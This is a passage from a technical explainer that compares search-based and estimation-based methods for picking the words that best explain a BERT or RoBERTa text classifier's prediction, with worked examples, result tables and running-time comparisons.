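| not, at | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| bad, all | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| bad, at | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The pair "not" and "bad" has the best sufficiency. The best pair for comprehensiveness is "not" and "all", because removing them leaves "bad at", and "bad" without "not" is strong evidence for a negative label. A developer who wants the best explanation for each measure therefore has to search twice.

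### Exhaustive and random search

Exhaustive search runs the classifier on every set and returns the best one. It takes one forward pass per set, so it is practical only for short texts. At the 50% level, a text of 12 tokens has 924 sets and a text of 13 has 1,716, so a limit of 1,000 passes is enough for the first but not the second. Hase and colleagues used exhaustive search on the 500 shortest test sentences of SST-2, where it shows how close the other methods come to the optimum.

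Random search draws sets of *k* tokens at random, runs the classifier on each, and keeps the best set. This is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because 1,000 draws have a 63% chance of including at least one of the best 0.1% of all sets, regardless of the text's length.

On a long text, however, a set in the best 0.1% can still be much worse than the best one. For example, a search might keep 7 of the 122 tokens in a BoolQ passage. If high confidence depends on two particular words, about three of 1,000 random sets will contain both. If it depends on four, there is only a 0.4% chance that any of the 1,000 sets contains all four.

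Hase and colleagues also tried random search with sets smaller than *k*, but it did better with exactly *k* tokens. They also required exactly *k* tokens from their other search methods, except Anchors, for which they could set only a maximum.

### Parallel Local Search

Unlike random search, local search uses earlier results by making small changes to the best set found so far. The usual change is a swap, which hides one kept token and restores one hidden token, so the set always contains *k* tokens.

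A search that swaps one word at a time can get stuck at a set that no single swap improves, even when a better set exists. Suppose it starts with "at" and "all", where the confidence is 0.50. The four possible swaps lower the confidence to 0.35, 0.30, 0.15 or 0.10, so the search would stop there, although "not" and "bad", two swaps away, would give 0.85.

Hase and colleagues' Parallel Local Search has two ways around this: it starts from several places, and it can look further than one swap away. With a budget of 1,000 forward passes, it works as follows:

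1. Start ten runs, each with its own random set of *k* tokens and a budget of 100 forward passes. Measure the objective (sufficiency or comprehensiveness) for each starting set.
2. For each run, take a random walk from its current set, one swap at a time, until the walk reaches a set that none of the ten runs has tried. A shared list records the sets already tried.
3. Run the classifier on the ten new sets as one batch.
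4. Move a run to its new set only if the objective improves. Otherwise the run stays where it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget is gone, and return the best set from any run.

In the example, a run that starts with "at" and "all" might first try "not" and "all" and reject it. The next walk begins at "at" and "all" again. If it steps to "not" and "all", it must take another step because that pair is already on the list, and one of the four swaps available there leads to "not" and "bad". Once the run has tried all four neighbours of "at" and "all", "not" and "bad" is the only pair left, so the walk continues until it reaches that pair. This run finds the best pair by its sixth forward pass, even without other runs.

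More random starts give the search more chances to succeed. Each start has a one in six chance of being the pair "not" and "bad", so ten independent starts have about an 84% chance of including that pair.

Real texts have far too many sets for a run to exhaust this way. A set of *k* tokens from a text of *n* has *k* × (*n* − *k*) neighbours one swap away, which is 100 for an SNLI input with 5 of 25 tokens kept and 805 for a BoolQ passage with 7 of 122. A run of 100 passes cannot try every swap from one BoolQ set. On long texts, most runs will therefore run out of passes while improvements are still available, and the longer walks matter mainly for short texts.

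The *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”* reports that Hase and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 25 runs and chose 10. Using several runs also saves time, because a graphics processor handles a batch of ten inputs much faster than ten inputs one after another. They also tried simulated annealing, a similar algorithm that sometimes accepts a worse set, especially early in the search, but moving only when the objective improved worked better. At one sparsity level, Parallel Local Search and random search each took about five hours to explain and evaluate 500 texts from Evidence Inference, the dataset with the longest documents.

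### Using gradients to choose sets

Taylor Search also makes swaps, but it uses gradients to predict which swap will help most. Blocked attention makes this possible because it treats each token's visibility as a number between 0 and 1. Let *gᵢ* be the slope of the loss with respect to the visibility of token *i*, where the loss is low when the classifier is confident in the original label. Restoring token *i* and hiding token *j* then changes the loss by approximately

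*gᵢ − gⱼ*

One forward and one backward pass give all the slopes needed to predict the effect of all 805 swaps in the BoolQ example. Ebrahimi and colleagues had used the same kind of prediction in HotFlip, a method for finding small changes that fool a text classifier.

The prediction is often unreliable. For a hidden token, the slope describes the effect of making it very slightly visible, which can differ greatly from the effect of restoring it completely. The formula also adds the two changes as if they were independent. To guard against bad choices, Taylor Search uses a beam search, which keeps several candidate sets at each step. The beam holds three sets in the description but five in the supplement's table of final settings, which also lists 50 steps.

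The printed rule for choosing a swap also appears to have the wrong sign. For sufficiency, the search should choose the swap with the lowest *gᵢ − gⱼ*, because that reduces the loss most. Hase and colleagues write that it chooses the highest for sufficiency and the lowest for comprehensiveness. This may be only a notation error, but the same error in the code would make Taylor Search perform worse than it should. The code is public, so readers can check it.

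Gradient Search gives every token an adjustable number, which a standard function converts into the probability of keeping that token. At each step, it randomly draws a set of tokens to keep according to these probabilities, runs the classifier, and uses the gradient to adjust the numbers. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax lets the gradient pass through the random draw. The search adds a penalty for keeping many more or fewer than 5% of the tokens. It measures the real objective after every 20 updates. At the end, it returns to the best state it measured and uses the tokens with the highest numbers as the explanation.

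Fong and Vedaldi had used a similar search to explain image classifications, with partial masks that can dim a region without removing it. Hase and colleagues instead sample sets that either keep or remove each token, because their evaluation does the same. Each update takes a forward and a backward pass, and their version does not process inputs in batches, so it took ten hours, while Parallel Local Search took five hours on the same texts.

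### Ordered Search

Ordered Search starts from LIME scores. It spends the first 250 passes on estimating them and the remaining 750 on the sets that they favour, in order of their total score. To apply it to the four-word review, we need the confidence for the other ten combinations of words:

| Words kept | Confidence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.30 |
| bad | 0.05 |
| at | 0.45 |
| all | 0.48 |
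| not, bad, at | 0.87 |
| not, bad, all | 0.89 |
| not, at, all | 0.40 |
| bad, at, all | 0.12 |
| not, bad, at, all | 0.90 |

If LIME gives all 16 combinations equal weight and applies no penalty, its scores are 0.31 for "not", 0.08 for "bad", 0.05 for "all" and 0.01 for "at". "Not" and "bad" have the highest total of any pair, 0.39, followed by "not" and "all" with 0.36, so Ordered Search would try the best pair first.

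The program keeps a queue of the most promising candidates and adds slightly lower-scoring ones as it goes, so it does not have to list every possible set and sort the totals. This is efficient only because each total is a plain sum. If the scoring rule included interactions between pairs of words, even the highest-scoring set could be too hard to compute.

The method depends heavily on LIME when the text is long, because 750 passes then cover only small variations on the top-scoring set. If LIME gives a low score to a necessary word, the search may never try a set that contains it. Hase and colleagues tested LIME budgets from 10 to 750 passes and chose 250.

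### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) had the different aim of helping people predict how a classifier will treat other texts. LIME may give "not" a positive score in *This movie is not bad*, and a reader could wrongly conclude that "not" is favourable in general. Ribeiro and colleagues instead look for a rule, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the label is positive". The words in the rule are the anchor.

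An anchor's *precision* is the probability that the label stays the same when the other words change at random:

*precision(A) = P(label of z = label of x)*

Here *z* is a random variation of the text *x* that keeps every word in *A*. The search must establish with high probability that the precision is at least 0.95. The best qualifying anchor is the one with the highest *coverage*, the probability that the rule applies to a random variation of the text.

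The search builds anchors one word at a time. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each word, and estimates each candidate's precision by running the classifier on random variations of the text. Testing all candidates equally would waste forward passes on poor ones, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each candidate is like a slot machine with an unknown payout rate and each forward pass is one pull of the lever.

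Their bandit algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In every round, it tests the candidate with the best average so far and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops once the rival's upper limit is no more than a small tolerance above the leader's lower limit. Most passes therefore go to candidates whose precision is close to the best. Adding only the best word each time could still make an early mistake permanent, so the full method uses a beam search that keeps ten partial rules.

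Suppose that each random variation of the four-word review removes each word outside the anchor with probability 1/2. The anchors "not" and "bad" each have a precision of 0.5, while "at" and "all" each have at most 0.375. The search therefore starts with "not" or "bad" and then adds the other, which raises the precision to 1.

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) points out that the released software differs from the published method. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech, but by default the software replaces each word outside the anchor with the token "UNK" with probability 1/2. The software also looks for the shortest qualifying anchor, because coverage can be slow to compute and requires a collection of texts.

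These defaults can leave a repeated word out of the anchor, as Lopardo and colleagues show mathematically for simple rules. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever a review contains both "great" and "food", and "food" occurs five times. At least one copy of "food" remains in about 97% of the variations, so "great" qualifies as an anchor on its own. The shortest anchor therefore omits "food", although the classifier would never answer "positive" without it.

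Anchors also has a different objective from sufficiency. Its precision depends on the label, not the confidence, and about half of the other words remain in each variation. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) reports that on IMDB film reviews, Anchors' explanations passed a test with random changes to the other words 89.1% of the time, but a test with all the other words masked only 39.6% of the time. On SNLI, the figures were about 35% and 40%.

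Hase and colleagues limited Anchors to 1,000 forward passes and blocked attention to the words it removed. It still took more than three times as long as their own search methods, and up to 17 hours for 500 texts. Without such a limit, Anchors failed to finish within ten minutes on about 20% of the reviews in the same 2025 experiments on IMDB.

Two recent methods are designed to avoid this computation. *MAnchors* (2025) stores rules from earlier explanations and adapts them to new inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* trains the classifier to produce a sufficient set of words along with its prediction, so no search is needed afterwards. Like counterfactual training, this can only be done before deployment.

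### Searching over orderings

Zhou and Shah search for an ordering of all the words instead of a set. A text of *L* words has *L*! orderings, which is over 3.6 million for ten words and about 10¹⁷ for 19, the average length in their experiments. Two properties of sufficiency and comprehensiveness make the problem manageable.

They call the first property *value-agnostic*, meaning that a measure depends only on how the scores rank the words. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as scores of 0.6 and 0.5, so a search only has to consider orderings, not every possible list of scores.

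The other property is *additivity*. A measure *m* is additive if it has the form

*m(x, e) = Σ h(x, e⁽ˡ⁾)*

where *l* runs from 0 to *L* and *e⁽ˡ⁾* contains only the *l* most important words. Once a search has chosen the top three words, the terms for *l* = 0 to 3 are fixed, whatever order the rest take. It can therefore compare unfinished orderings and drop the weak ones early. Zhou and Shah's beam search does this as follows:

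1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend each unfinished ordering with every word it does not yet contain.
3. Add up the terms known so far and keep the *B* best orderings, where *B* is the beam size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the orderings are complete, and return the best.

The search maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so each extension needs one forward pass with the top words removed and one with only those words kept. With a beam size of 1, a 19-word text needs 190 extensions, or 380 passes. On Zhou and Shah's graphics card, the average time per text rose from 0.38 seconds with a beam size of 1 to only 4.37 seconds with a beam size of 100. Increasing the beam size beyond 10 brought little improvement.

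Combining the two measures also guides the search. With sufficiency alone and a beam of 1, a search on the four-word review would choose "all" first, because its confidence of 0.48 is the highest for a single word. It would then add "at", followed by "not" and "bad", a poor ordering. It would take a beam of 3 to keep "not" in contention long enough for "bad" to join it. The difference between the measures picks out "not" immediately:

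| First word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| bad | 0.50 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| all | 0.03 | 0.42 | −0.39 |
| at | 0.01 | 0.45 | −0.44 |

"Not" does little on its own, but removing it from the complete review reduces the confidence to 0.12.

Beam search may not find the best ordering. For short texts, a program can find it exactly, because each term depends only on which words are in the top *l*, not on their order. A ten-word text has only 1,024 subsets of words, and once the classifier has run on all of them, the program can work out the best ordering without checking all 3.6 million orderings separately. A 19-word text has 524,288 subsets, which is too many for routine use.

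A search can also start with the complete text and remove words one at a time. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) applies this method, called *greedy pruning*, to the written reasoning of large language models. At each step, it deletes the token whose removal least reduces an objective such as the likelihood of the model's answer, and the order of deletion ranks the tokens. On the four-word review, the same procedure would delete "at", then "all", then "bad", so the best pair, "not" and "bad", would remain after two deletions. It would find this pair without a beam because both words are present from the start, whereas a search that starts with no words has to choose one before it can score them together. The paper leaves beam search for this task to future work.

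Searches of this kind require much more computation on long texts because the number of candidates grows with the square of the length. Greedy pruning of a 483-token document, the average length in Evidence Inference, would need over 116,000 forward passes. Recent work on images addresses the same problem. *Less is More* (2025) builds an ordering from both ends, using weak candidates found in the forward search to fill the bottom ranks. *PhaseWin* (2026) divides the search into phases and discards unpromising regions without rescoring them each time. Both ideas could apply to words, but they still need testing on text classifiers.

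### Choosing between a set and an ordering

Hase and colleagues' method searches separately at each sparsity level, so a larger set does not have to contain the smaller ones. In the four-word review, the best single word for sufficiency is "all", but the best pair is "not" and "bad", so "all" would disappear from a longer explanation. An ordering's top two words always include its top word, so it cannot give the best set at both lengths.

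An ordering covers every explanation length with one search. Finding separate sets at four sparsity levels takes four searches, or 4,000 passes at Hase and colleagues' usual budget. But *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues, for images, that many uses need only one short explanation. Its method first looks for the best set of a fixed size and extends it to an ordering only when a test requires one.

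Neither a set nor an ordering shows how much more one word matters than another. A set marks "not" and "bad" as equally important, while an ordering puts "not" above "bad" and "bad" above "all" without showing how large the gaps are. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this limitation but argue that many explanation tools display only the top words and that popular measures rarely take the sizes of scores into account. They add signs by shifting all the ranks by a constant, chosen so that the signs of the ranks match those of the leave-one-out scores as closely as possible. The shifted ranks separate words that support the label from words that oppose it, but neighbouring ranks always differ by 1, however much the words' effects differ.

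## Comparing search with estimation at equal cost

A search method can run the classifier many times and keep the best-scoring set of words, so it could beat an estimation method simply by using more computation. Hase and colleagues therefore allowed almost every method the same number of passes through the network per explanation, usually 1,000, counting each forward or backward pass as one. For each dataset, they fine-tuned ten standard BERT classifiers and ten with counterfactual training, using different random seeds, and explained the predictions on 500 test inputs.

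The budget includes the passes that score the finished explanation. LIME used 996 passes to estimate its scores and four to evaluate them, one for each sparsity level. Integrated gradients used 498 forward and 498 backward passes, plus four evaluation passes. Random search and Parallel Local Search score every set they try, so they needed no extra passes at the end.

### Results with 1,000 passes

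The table gives the results, in points, for three of the datasets. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. "CT" stands for counterfactual training.

| Dataset | Method | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, CT | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| | Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
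| | Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| | Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 2.15 | −1.56 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| | Integrated gradients | 20.78 | 9.05 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| | Random search | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| | Parallel Local Search | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | LIME | −16.07 | −14.92 | 47.60 | 33.97 |
| | Integrated gradients | 1.22 | −2.98 | 26.51 | 20.87 |
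| | Random search | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| | Parallel Local Search | −20.76 | −20.33 | 56.31 | 38.71 |

With FEVER and MultiRC included, there are five datasets, two measures and two kinds of training, or 20 comparisons between any two methods. Parallel Local Search beat random search in all 20, though sometimes by very little. Its lead was 0.11 points on sufficiency for SNLI with standard models, and 17 points on comprehensiveness for BoolQ.

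No other method beat random search consistently. Ordered Search beat it in 11 of the 20 comparisons. Anchors, Gradient Search and Taylor Search beat it only once between them, when Taylor Search won by 0.22 points on Evidence Inference, so a poorly guided search can do worse than a random one. These three methods also lost to LIME in 57 of 60 comparisons, which shows that searching does not guarantee a good score.

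LIME was the best of the estimation methods, but it lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, though one of those losses, on MultiRC, was by only 0.07 points. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in seven of ten, mostly on the longer documents. Parallel Local Search beat LIME in every comparison on sufficiency and in nine of ten on comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues give 12.9 points as Parallel Local Search's largest gain over LIME on sufficiency, but that is only for counterfactually trained models. With standard models, the gain on SNLI was 21.65 points.

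The results for RoBERTa were similar. Hase and colleagues ran LIME, random search and Parallel Local Search on counterfactually trained RoBERTa models for SNLI and FEVER, and Parallel Local Search scored best on both measures for both datasets.

They also checked whether the results depended on measuring confidence as a probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 both count as 9 points, but the first is a much larger change in the evidence. An alternative is to use the log-odds,

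*ln [p / (1 − p)]*

which fall by 2.40 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. On Evidence Inference and MultiRC, the three methods kept the same order with either version of each measure.

### How fair the comparison was to estimation methods

Integrated gradients did worse than random search in all 20 comparisons. But Hase and colleagues tested only one version of the method, with a text of mask tokens as the baseline input. Aghababaei and colleagues later compared four baselines and found this one the worst. Counterfactual training would not have prepared the model for this baseline, because in this experiment it removed words by blocking attention and never used the mask token. Integrated gradients might have done better with a zero baseline.

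Plain gradients did even worse, with a comprehensiveness of 2.43 on BoolQ for standard models. Hase and colleagues added up each token's slopes, so positive and negative slopes could cancel. They ran this method with only one forward and one backward pass, because more passes would not have changed the result.

The search methods also had an advantage because Hase and colleagues tuned several of them for sufficiency on validation data from SNLI or BoolQ, but ran LIME with its software's default settings. Better similarity weights might have helped LIME, but tuning doesn't explain why random search did so well, because random search has almost nothing to tune.

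### Why random search is strong on short texts

For an average SNLI input of 25 tokens, random search has these chances of finding the set with the best sufficiency:

| Share kept | Tokens kept | Possible sets | Chance that 1,000 draws include the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 300 | 96% |
| 10% | 3 | 2,300 | 35% |
| 20% | 5 | 53,130 | 2% |
| 50% | 13 | 5,200,300 | 0.02% |

(The last column assumes that there is a single best set and that the same set can come up more than once.)

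A more sophisticated method has little room to improve on random search at either end of the table. At the 5% level, random search is nearly exhaustive. At the 50% level, it has almost no chance of finding the best set, but it can find one that is nearly as good. If the prediction depends on two particular words, a random choice of 13 tokens out of 25 contains both of them 26% of the time, so about 260 of the 1,000 sets will include both, and the search can pick the best of those.

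Random search is less effective on long texts, especially for comprehensiveness. Suppose a 122-token BoolQ passage contains several words that support the answer, any one of which is enough to keep the classifier confident. At the strictest level, the search may remove only six tokens. If there are two such words, 1,000 random sets have an 87% chance of including one that removes both. If there are three, the chance of removing them all is less than 7%. Parallel Local Search can find the words one at a time if removing the first lowers the confidence at least slightly, because it keeps that word removed while it looks for the next. This would explain why its lead over random search is so much larger on BoolQ than on SNLI.

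On the short SST-2 sentences, exhaustive search shows how far each method falls short of the best possible score:

| Method | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, CT | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.29 | 49.26 |
| Parallel Local Search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.28 | 49.25 |
| Random search | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |
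| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 17.69 | 30.03 | 24.19 |

Parallel Local Search found the optimum for sufficiency and missed it by 0.01 points for comprehensiveness. LIME fell about 3 to 4 points short, probably because separate scores for each word cannot capture how words combine. A lack of data is a less likely cause, since LIME used 996 samples and a ten-token sentence has only 1,024 possible combinations of words.

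### One ranking or four searches

Each explanation had a budget of 1,000 passes, but the averages in the tables cover four sparsity levels. Parallel Local Search therefore used 4,000 passes for each average, whereas LIME used 1,000 because it cut off one ranking at four points. The same ranking can also be used for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Producing the best sets for both measures at all four levels takes 8,000 passes with a search and 1,004 with LIME.

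The fair comparison depends on what the explanation is for. A person who receives a rejection letter with five highlighted words needs only one set of words, so it is fair to give each method 1,000 passes. A developer who wants a slider that reveals more and more words needs a set for every position. Hase and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the four levels represent different settings a user might want, not four explanations that the same user needs at once.

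In the stricter test, a search had 1,000 passes for all four levels together, or 250 per level. Search won 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won 8. There were 24 comparisons because this test included SST-2. The total for search is a little generous because it counts a win by any of three methods. Parallel Local Search alone scored better than LIME in 14 comparisons and tied in one.

LIME's wins were almost all of one kind. Seven of the eight were on comprehensiveness, and all eight were on datasets whose documents average more than 100 tokens. The comprehensiveness scores for standard models make the effect of the budget clear:

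| Dataset | LIME, 1,000 passes in total | Random search, 250 per level | Parallel Local Search, 250 per level | Random search, 1,000 per level | Parallel Local Search, 1,000 per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.17 | 86.10 | 87.25 | 87.36 | 87.95 |
| BoolQ | 52.03 | 49.46 | 54.85 | 55.78 | 72.78 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 | 32.31 | 28.38 | 35.29 | 39.95 |
| FEVER | 33.86 | 29.13 | 25.81 | 32.47 | 37.72 |
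| Evidence Inference | 47.61 | 38.79 | 41.90 | 42.81 | 56.31 |

On SNLI, 250 passes are nearly as good as 1,000. On BoolQ, the extra passes add 18 points to Parallel Local Search. On MultiRC and FEVER, Parallel Local Search is worse than random search with 250 passes and better with 1,000. With 250 passes, each of its ten runs has only 25, and each swap changes two tokens in a document of several hundred. Random search tries 250 unrelated sets instead, which is probably a better use of so few passes.

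Hase and colleagues write that Parallel Local Search overtakes random search early on SNLI and FEVER, but in their figures the crossover for comprehensiveness on FEVER comes somewhere after 250 passes. They also found that Parallel Local Search was still improving on FEVER at 1,000 passes, when random search and Ordered Search had levelled off. The main results may therefore understate how well it performs on long documents when given more passes.

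Ordered Search uses only a quarter of its passes for LIME and the rest for a search. On comprehensiveness, it scored lower than LIME in all eight comparisons on the four datasets with long documents, even though it had 1,000 passes at each level. LIME estimates a separate coefficient for each of hundreds of tokens in these documents, and 250 samples are too few to do this well. Using the other 750 passes for more samples gave higher comprehensiveness than using them for a search, which is further evidence that LIME makes good use of its passes on long documents.

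### Passes and hours

Equal numbers of passes do not take equal amounts of time. The *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”* gives the running times for explaining 500 Evidence Inference inputs at one sparsity level on a single graphics card:

| Method | Time for 500 inputs | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.5 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
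| LIME | 2.5 hours | 18 seconds |
| Ordered Search | 3 hours | 22 seconds |
| Random search, Taylor Search, Parallel Local Search | 5 hours each | 36 seconds |
| Gradient Search | 10 hours | 72 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | 11 hours | 79 seconds |
| Anchors | 17 hours | 122 seconds |

Part of the difference arises because a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass. Batching, which Parallel Local Search uses and Gradient Search does not, also matters. Software must account for some of the rest, because random search took twice as long as LIME even though it could run its inputs in batches just as large, since no draw depends on the result of another.

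For four sparsity levels and one measure, Parallel Local Search would need about 20 hours, while LIME would still need only about 2.5 hours because it uses the same ranking at every level. Hase and colleagues advise practitioners to compare running times as well as passes. For long documents, comparing running times favours LIME more than the main results suggest.

### Beam search for complete rankings

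A search doesn't have to start again at every sparsity level. The beam search that Zhou and Shah proposed produces one ranking for every length, as LIME does. They tested it on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier with sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, and removed words by deletion. On their scale, 1 corresponds to 100 points:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
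|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, beam size 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| Beam search, beam size 1 | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.697 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Although the search targets only the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, it also came first on each measure. Most of its lead over LIME came from comprehensiveness. On sufficiency, every method except plain gradients and random order scored below 0.05, so there was little room for improvement.

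Zhou and Shah matched the methods by time instead of by forward passes. Beam search with a beam size of 100 took 4.37 seconds per sentence, and LIME took 4.75, but the larger beam relies heavily on batching. For a sentence of average length, a beam size of 100 needs up to about 31,000 passes, compared with 380 for a beam size of 1. The larger beam needs fewer if the program reuses results when two orderings contain the same words. It did up to 82 times as many passes as the smaller beam in less than 12 times as long. It would compare much less well with LIME on a slower machine, or with a commercial classifier that charges for every request.

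The result for a beam size of 1 is therefore more persuasive. The search took 0.38 seconds, less than a tenth of LIME's time, and scored 0.697 against LIME's 0.649. A developer who wants to rank all the words in a short sentence can get a better score than LIME's with less computation.

Zhou and Shah tested one classifier on one dataset of short sentences, and they left out sentences with middling sentiment. On a 122-token BoolQ passage, even a beam search of size 1 takes about 15,000 passes, well above the budgets in Hase and colleagues' experiment.

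### Leave-one-out in several rounds

Leave-one-out did poorly in Zhou and Shah's comparison, slightly worse than integrated gradients. It did far better in the experiments of Madsen and colleagues, who used RoBERTa classifiers with masked fine-tuning. They masked the top-ranked tokens in rounds of 10%, recalculated the importance scores after each round, and compared the classifier's accuracy along the way with its accuracy under random masking:

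*score = average of [accuracy with random masking − accuracy with masking by importance]*

The average covers all levels of masking, and a higher score is better. A second, relative version divides the score by what an ideal explanation is supposed to achieve:

*relative score = score / average of [accuracy with random masking − accuracy with everything masked]*

| Method | SST-2, score | SST-2, relative score | BoolQ, score | BoolQ, relative score |
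|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, beam size 10 | 56.4 | 187% | 21.2 | 261% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171% | 26.3 | 323% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 106% | 9.6 | 118% |
| Plain gradients | 12.2 | 40% | 4.1 | 50% |

Many relative scores are above 100% because an explanation can do better than the supposed ideal. In the ideal case, masking removes all useful information at once, so accuracy falls straight to the level for a completely masked text. On SST-2, that level is about 51%, the share of the more common label. But masking by signed scores can push the classifier towards the wrong label, and accuracy then falls below 51%. The two scores for beam search imply that the classifier's average accuracy over all levels of masking was only about 25%.

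A relative score of 187% therefore does not mean that an explanation is nearly twice as faithful as a perfect one. Madsen and colleagues consider the percentages valid only for absolute rankings. The unadjusted scores are the right ones for comparing signed methods.

Beam search won on SST-2 and on most of the other datasets where Madsen and colleagues could run it, but leave-one-out won clearly on BoolQ. They explain this by noting that beam search only approximates the best ordering. Two other reasons are possible. Their beam search lowers the classifier's confidence as much as possible after every token, whereas the score depends on accuracy after every 10% of tokens. They also recalculated the leave-one-out scores after each round but ran beam search only once, on the complete text.

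The recalculation makes leave-one-out much closer to a search. In the sentence with three redundant adjectives, leave-one-out at first scores each of them zero. But if earlier rounds happen to mask two of them, the third becomes decisive and goes to the top of the ranking. This may be why leave-one-out did so much better here than in Zhou and Shah's experiment, where they calculated it only once. The two experiments also differ in classifier training, word removal and what they measured, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

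Repeated leave-one-out needs far fewer forward passes than beam search. Ten rounds on a 100-token text take at most about 1,000 passes, close to the budget in Hase and colleagues' main experiment. Madsen and colleagues estimate that beam search needs on the order of *B* × *T*² passes for a beam size of *B* and a text of *T* tokens. With a beam size of 10, that is 100,000 passes for the same text, although many of them are redundant. On the whole SST-2 test set, beam search took 18 minutes and leave-one-out took 9. On bAbI-2, which has longer texts, beam search took almost 21 hours and leave-one-out took 39 minutes. Madsen and colleagues could not run beam search on four datasets with long texts, including the IMDB film reviews.

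### Which method to use

The best choice depends on the length of the text, the number of passes available, and whether the user needs one set of words or a complete ranking. For the goal of scoring well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the evidence supports these choices:

| Text | Explanation needed | Forward passes | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12 tokens | One set of words | Up to 1,000 | Exhaustive search |
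| A sentence | One set of words | 250 or more | Parallel Local Search; random search is simpler and nearly as good |
| A sentence | Complete ranking | A few hundred | Beam search with a beam size of 1 |
| A long document | One set of words | 1,000 or more | Parallel Local Search |
| A long document | Sets of several sizes | About 1,000 in total | LIME |
| A long document, with a classifier trained on masked texts | Complete ranking | About 10 per token | Leave-one-out, recalculated after each round |

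The case for LIME on long documents is strongest for comprehensiveness. On sufficiency, LIME and the best search method were within 2 points of each other on the three datasets with the longest documents, with 1,000 passes for all four levels. LIME's main advantage there is that one ranking covers every size.

If there is time for only one forward and one backward pass, plain gradients are the only option among these methods. Scoring each token by the length of its gradient, as Zhou and Shah did, is better than summing the gradient's slopes. In their experiment, gradient length ranked tokens clearly better than random order but much worse than LIME did.

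All the scores in this comparison come from BERT and RoBERTa models with 110 to 125 million parameters. Each method needs as many passes on a larger classifier as on a smaller one, but every pass takes longer. That makes LIME and small beams more appealing, though their ranking against the other methods could change with a different kind of model.

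## Why a better score can fail to mean a better explanation

Parallel Local Search looks for the words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness, the two measures Hase and colleagues used to compare it with other methods. LIME, one of those methods, optimises neither measure. The search's higher scores therefore show that it optimises well. Whether its explanations are also more faithful depends on how closely the two measures track faithfulness, and several experiments give reasons to doubt that they track it closely.

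### When the test resembles the method

An estimation method has a similar advantage if it removes words in the same way as the test. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a removal test is itself a way of measuring importance. If the test deletes a single word, the fall in confidence is that word's leave-one-out score, so the test measures how well another method agrees with leave-one-out.

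They compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier for SST-2. Leave-one-out deletes a word, and marginalisation replaces it with words that BERT proposes. The third method, HEDGE, scores a passage by replacing all the other words with padding and measuring how far the prediction is from the point where the label would change. Each test altered 20% of the words, and higher scores are better:

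| Method | Test deletes the top words | Test replaces the top words using BERT | Test pads the bottom words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marginalisation | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each of the three methods scores best on the test most similar to it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers can make any of them rank first by choosing the test, and should stop using such tests to compare methods.

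The first two columns are the best evidence for this because they differ only in the replacement function. Marginalisation's lead in the second column is small, but a related measure, the area under the confidence curve, reverses the order of the same two methods by larger margins. The padding test also differs in which words it alters (the least important ones), so HEDGE's win may not come from the padding alone.

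A ranking that scores best under several replacement functions is still informative, so these results don't require giving up such comparisons altogether. In Liu and colleagues' tests of decoder-only models, the order of the methods stayed broadly the same when the filler changed on LLaMA and Qwen, but not on Gemma.

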